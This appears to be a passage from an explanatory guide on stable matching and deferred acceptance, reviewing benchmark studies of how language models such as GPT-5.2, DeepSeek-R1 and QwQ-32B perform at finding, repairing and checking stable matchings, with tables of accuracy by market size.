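| DeepSeek-R1 | 64% | 56% | 88% | 96% |
| o3-mini | 58% | 57% | 87% | 99% |
| QwQ-32B | 36% | 28% | 75% | 97% |
| DeepSeek-70B | 26% | 22% | 77% | 89% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2% | 1% | 58% | 59% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | under 1% | under 1% | 57% | 53% |

The models produce stable matchings much less often as the number of participants grows, which the averages don't show. With 50 participants on each side and random rankings, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced a stable matching 8% of the time, and the other models never did.

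Giving the models step-by-step instructions for DA made little difference, because they already identified it as the right procedure but made mistakes in carrying it out. With random rankings, DA needs on average up to about 29 applications when each side has ten participants, and up to about 225 when each side has 50. A model that handles each application correctly 99% of the time would finish the smaller market without a mistake 75% of the time, and the larger one only 10% of the time.

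Hosseini and colleagues gave QwQ-32B extra training on worked examples. Its success rate rose from 83% to 100% in markets with 10 participants on each side and from 24% to 100% with 20, but stayed at 0% with 50.

Fauchard, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Preference Constraints*, tested six open models on 369 college admissions problems, in which a college can take several students. The problems had 5 to 20 students and varied in the number of places and the length of the students' preference lists. The two models trained to reason step by step did much better than the other four at respecting capacities, avoiding blocking pairs and finding the stable matching that students like best.

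One of the prompts included a working Python program for DA, which the model had to trace through because it couldn't run it. No style of prompt was consistently best. The researchers also gave the models feedback on failed answers and let them try up to five times, but the results sometimes peaked early and then got worse.

### Repairing and checking a matching

In the benchmark by Hosseini and colleagues, no model repaired more than 4% of matchings with just one blocking pair when there were 50 participants on each side and rankings were random. The models often returned a matching with more blocking pairs than the one they were given.

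Fixing one blocking pair can create another. If a worker and a firm leave their partners for each other, the two abandoned partners may form new blocking pairs. Fixing one pair after another can lead back to the original matching. Choosing the next pair at random eventually leads to a stable matching, but this may take many steps.

Checking whether a matching is stable doesn't require such a sequence. The models only had to check whether any two agents preferred each other to their current partners, and they still made many mistakes. Of the 1,050 matchings in this test, 600 were unstable, so always answering "unstable" would have scored 57%. The two weakest models scored about the same, often because they reported blocking pairs that didn't exist.

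The reasoning models were good at recognising matchings with many blocking pairs, but much less accurate when there was one or none. Auditors usually face matchings closer to the latter, because a serious attempt at a stable matching will have few blocking pairs. The short program described earlier, which goes down each student's list, avoids these mistakes.

### Results from 2026

*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model gpt-oss-120b. With strict rankings and 30 participants on each side, most of the models did fairly well at tasks with a standard step-by-step algorithm, such as finding a stable matching. They did much worse at finding rank-maximal matchings or those with the lowest rank sum, where accuracy fell to nearly zero for every model except GPT-5.2. A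 designer who wants rank efficiency therefore has even more reason to use a linear program.

The study also included ties in preferences, which allow stricter kinds of stability. A matching is "super stable" if no worker and firm who are not matched together both like each other at least as much as their current partners. It is "strongly stable" if there is no such pair in which at least one of the two would be strictly better off. A matching of either kind may not exist, but fast algorithms can find one or show that there is none.

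GPT-5.2 was the best of the four models. In these tests, the instructions told it to return an empty answer if no solution existed:

| Task | 10 on each side | 30 on each side |
|---|---|---|
| Find a strongly stable matching when one exists | 97% | 23% |
| Recognise that no strongly stable matching exists | 63% | 57% |
| Find a super stable matching when one exists | 87% | 0% |
| Recognise that no super stable matching exists | 65% | 97% |

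The 97% in the last row is misleading, because GPT-5.2 also failed to return any valid matching in 93% of the larger markets that did have a super stable one. It did well on the impossible cases largely because it rarely returned a matching, whether or not a super stable one existed.

Hosseini and colleagues also gave GPT-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b two more attempts, with feedback that named a blocking pair. This barely helped, because the models often claimed that no solution existed, which left no matching to correct.

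Fan, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference to Reciprocity*, used a language model to match 50 men and 50 women in a simulated marriage market. The model received everyone's complete rankings and produced a matching in one attempt. On average, 9.4 of the 2,500 possible pairs were blocking pairs. DA produced no blocking pairs and took an average of 873 proposals.

The study focuses mainly on markets without a central clearinghouse. Its simulated people met a few candidates at a time, judged them with a language model, and learned from past answers who was likely to accept them. This process left 16.3 blocking pairs and took about 16,600 proposals, but its average welfare was slightly higher than DA's, at 56.0 against 54.9. Stability can therefore reduce welfare somewhat in this kind of market. The scores come from the language model's judgements, so they are weak evidence of how happy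 real couples would be.

These percentages apply to the particular models and market sizes tested. Newer models may do better, and anyone considering one should test it on markets the size of their own.

### Running deferred acceptance as code

For ordinary stability, the administrator doesn't need a language model to produce the matching. DA takes a few dozen lines of code, and a laptop can run it for a large district in seconds. It always produces the same matching from the same lists, and the proofs of stability and strategyproofness apply to it.

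A language model can help write the program, but someone has to check which algorithm the program uses. When Hosseini and colleagues let models write and run code for the harder kinds of stability, the models' results improved. In small markets, the programs tried every possible matching, of which there are 3.6 million with ten participants on each side but about 2.7 × 10³² with 30. In larger markets, the models switched to search shortcuts, which often ran out of time or wrongly reported that no solution existed, although fast algorithms for these problems have been known for decades.

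If a language model produces a matching, the administrator can run the separate stability check on it. A matching that passes is stable however the model arrived at it. But the check doesn't show that students got the best stable matching, or that they had no reason to lie. The earlier example with three workers and three firms has three stable matchings, and all of them pass. If a worker's list can influence which one the model picks, the worker may gain by misreporting. Strategyproofness depends on what the rule would have done with other lists, so checking one result can't establish it.

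Language models are better suited to reading people's preferences, since families may describe them in their own words, but this step also needs checking. In the 2026 tests by Hosseini and colleagues, when a person listed only two of four items, the models were supposed to rank just those two but nearly always ranked all four. When there weren't enough acceptable items for everyone, the models also gave people items they hadn't listed instead of leaving them without one. In school choice, that could send a child to a school the family had deliberately left off its list. The family should confirm the final list before the district runs the matching program.
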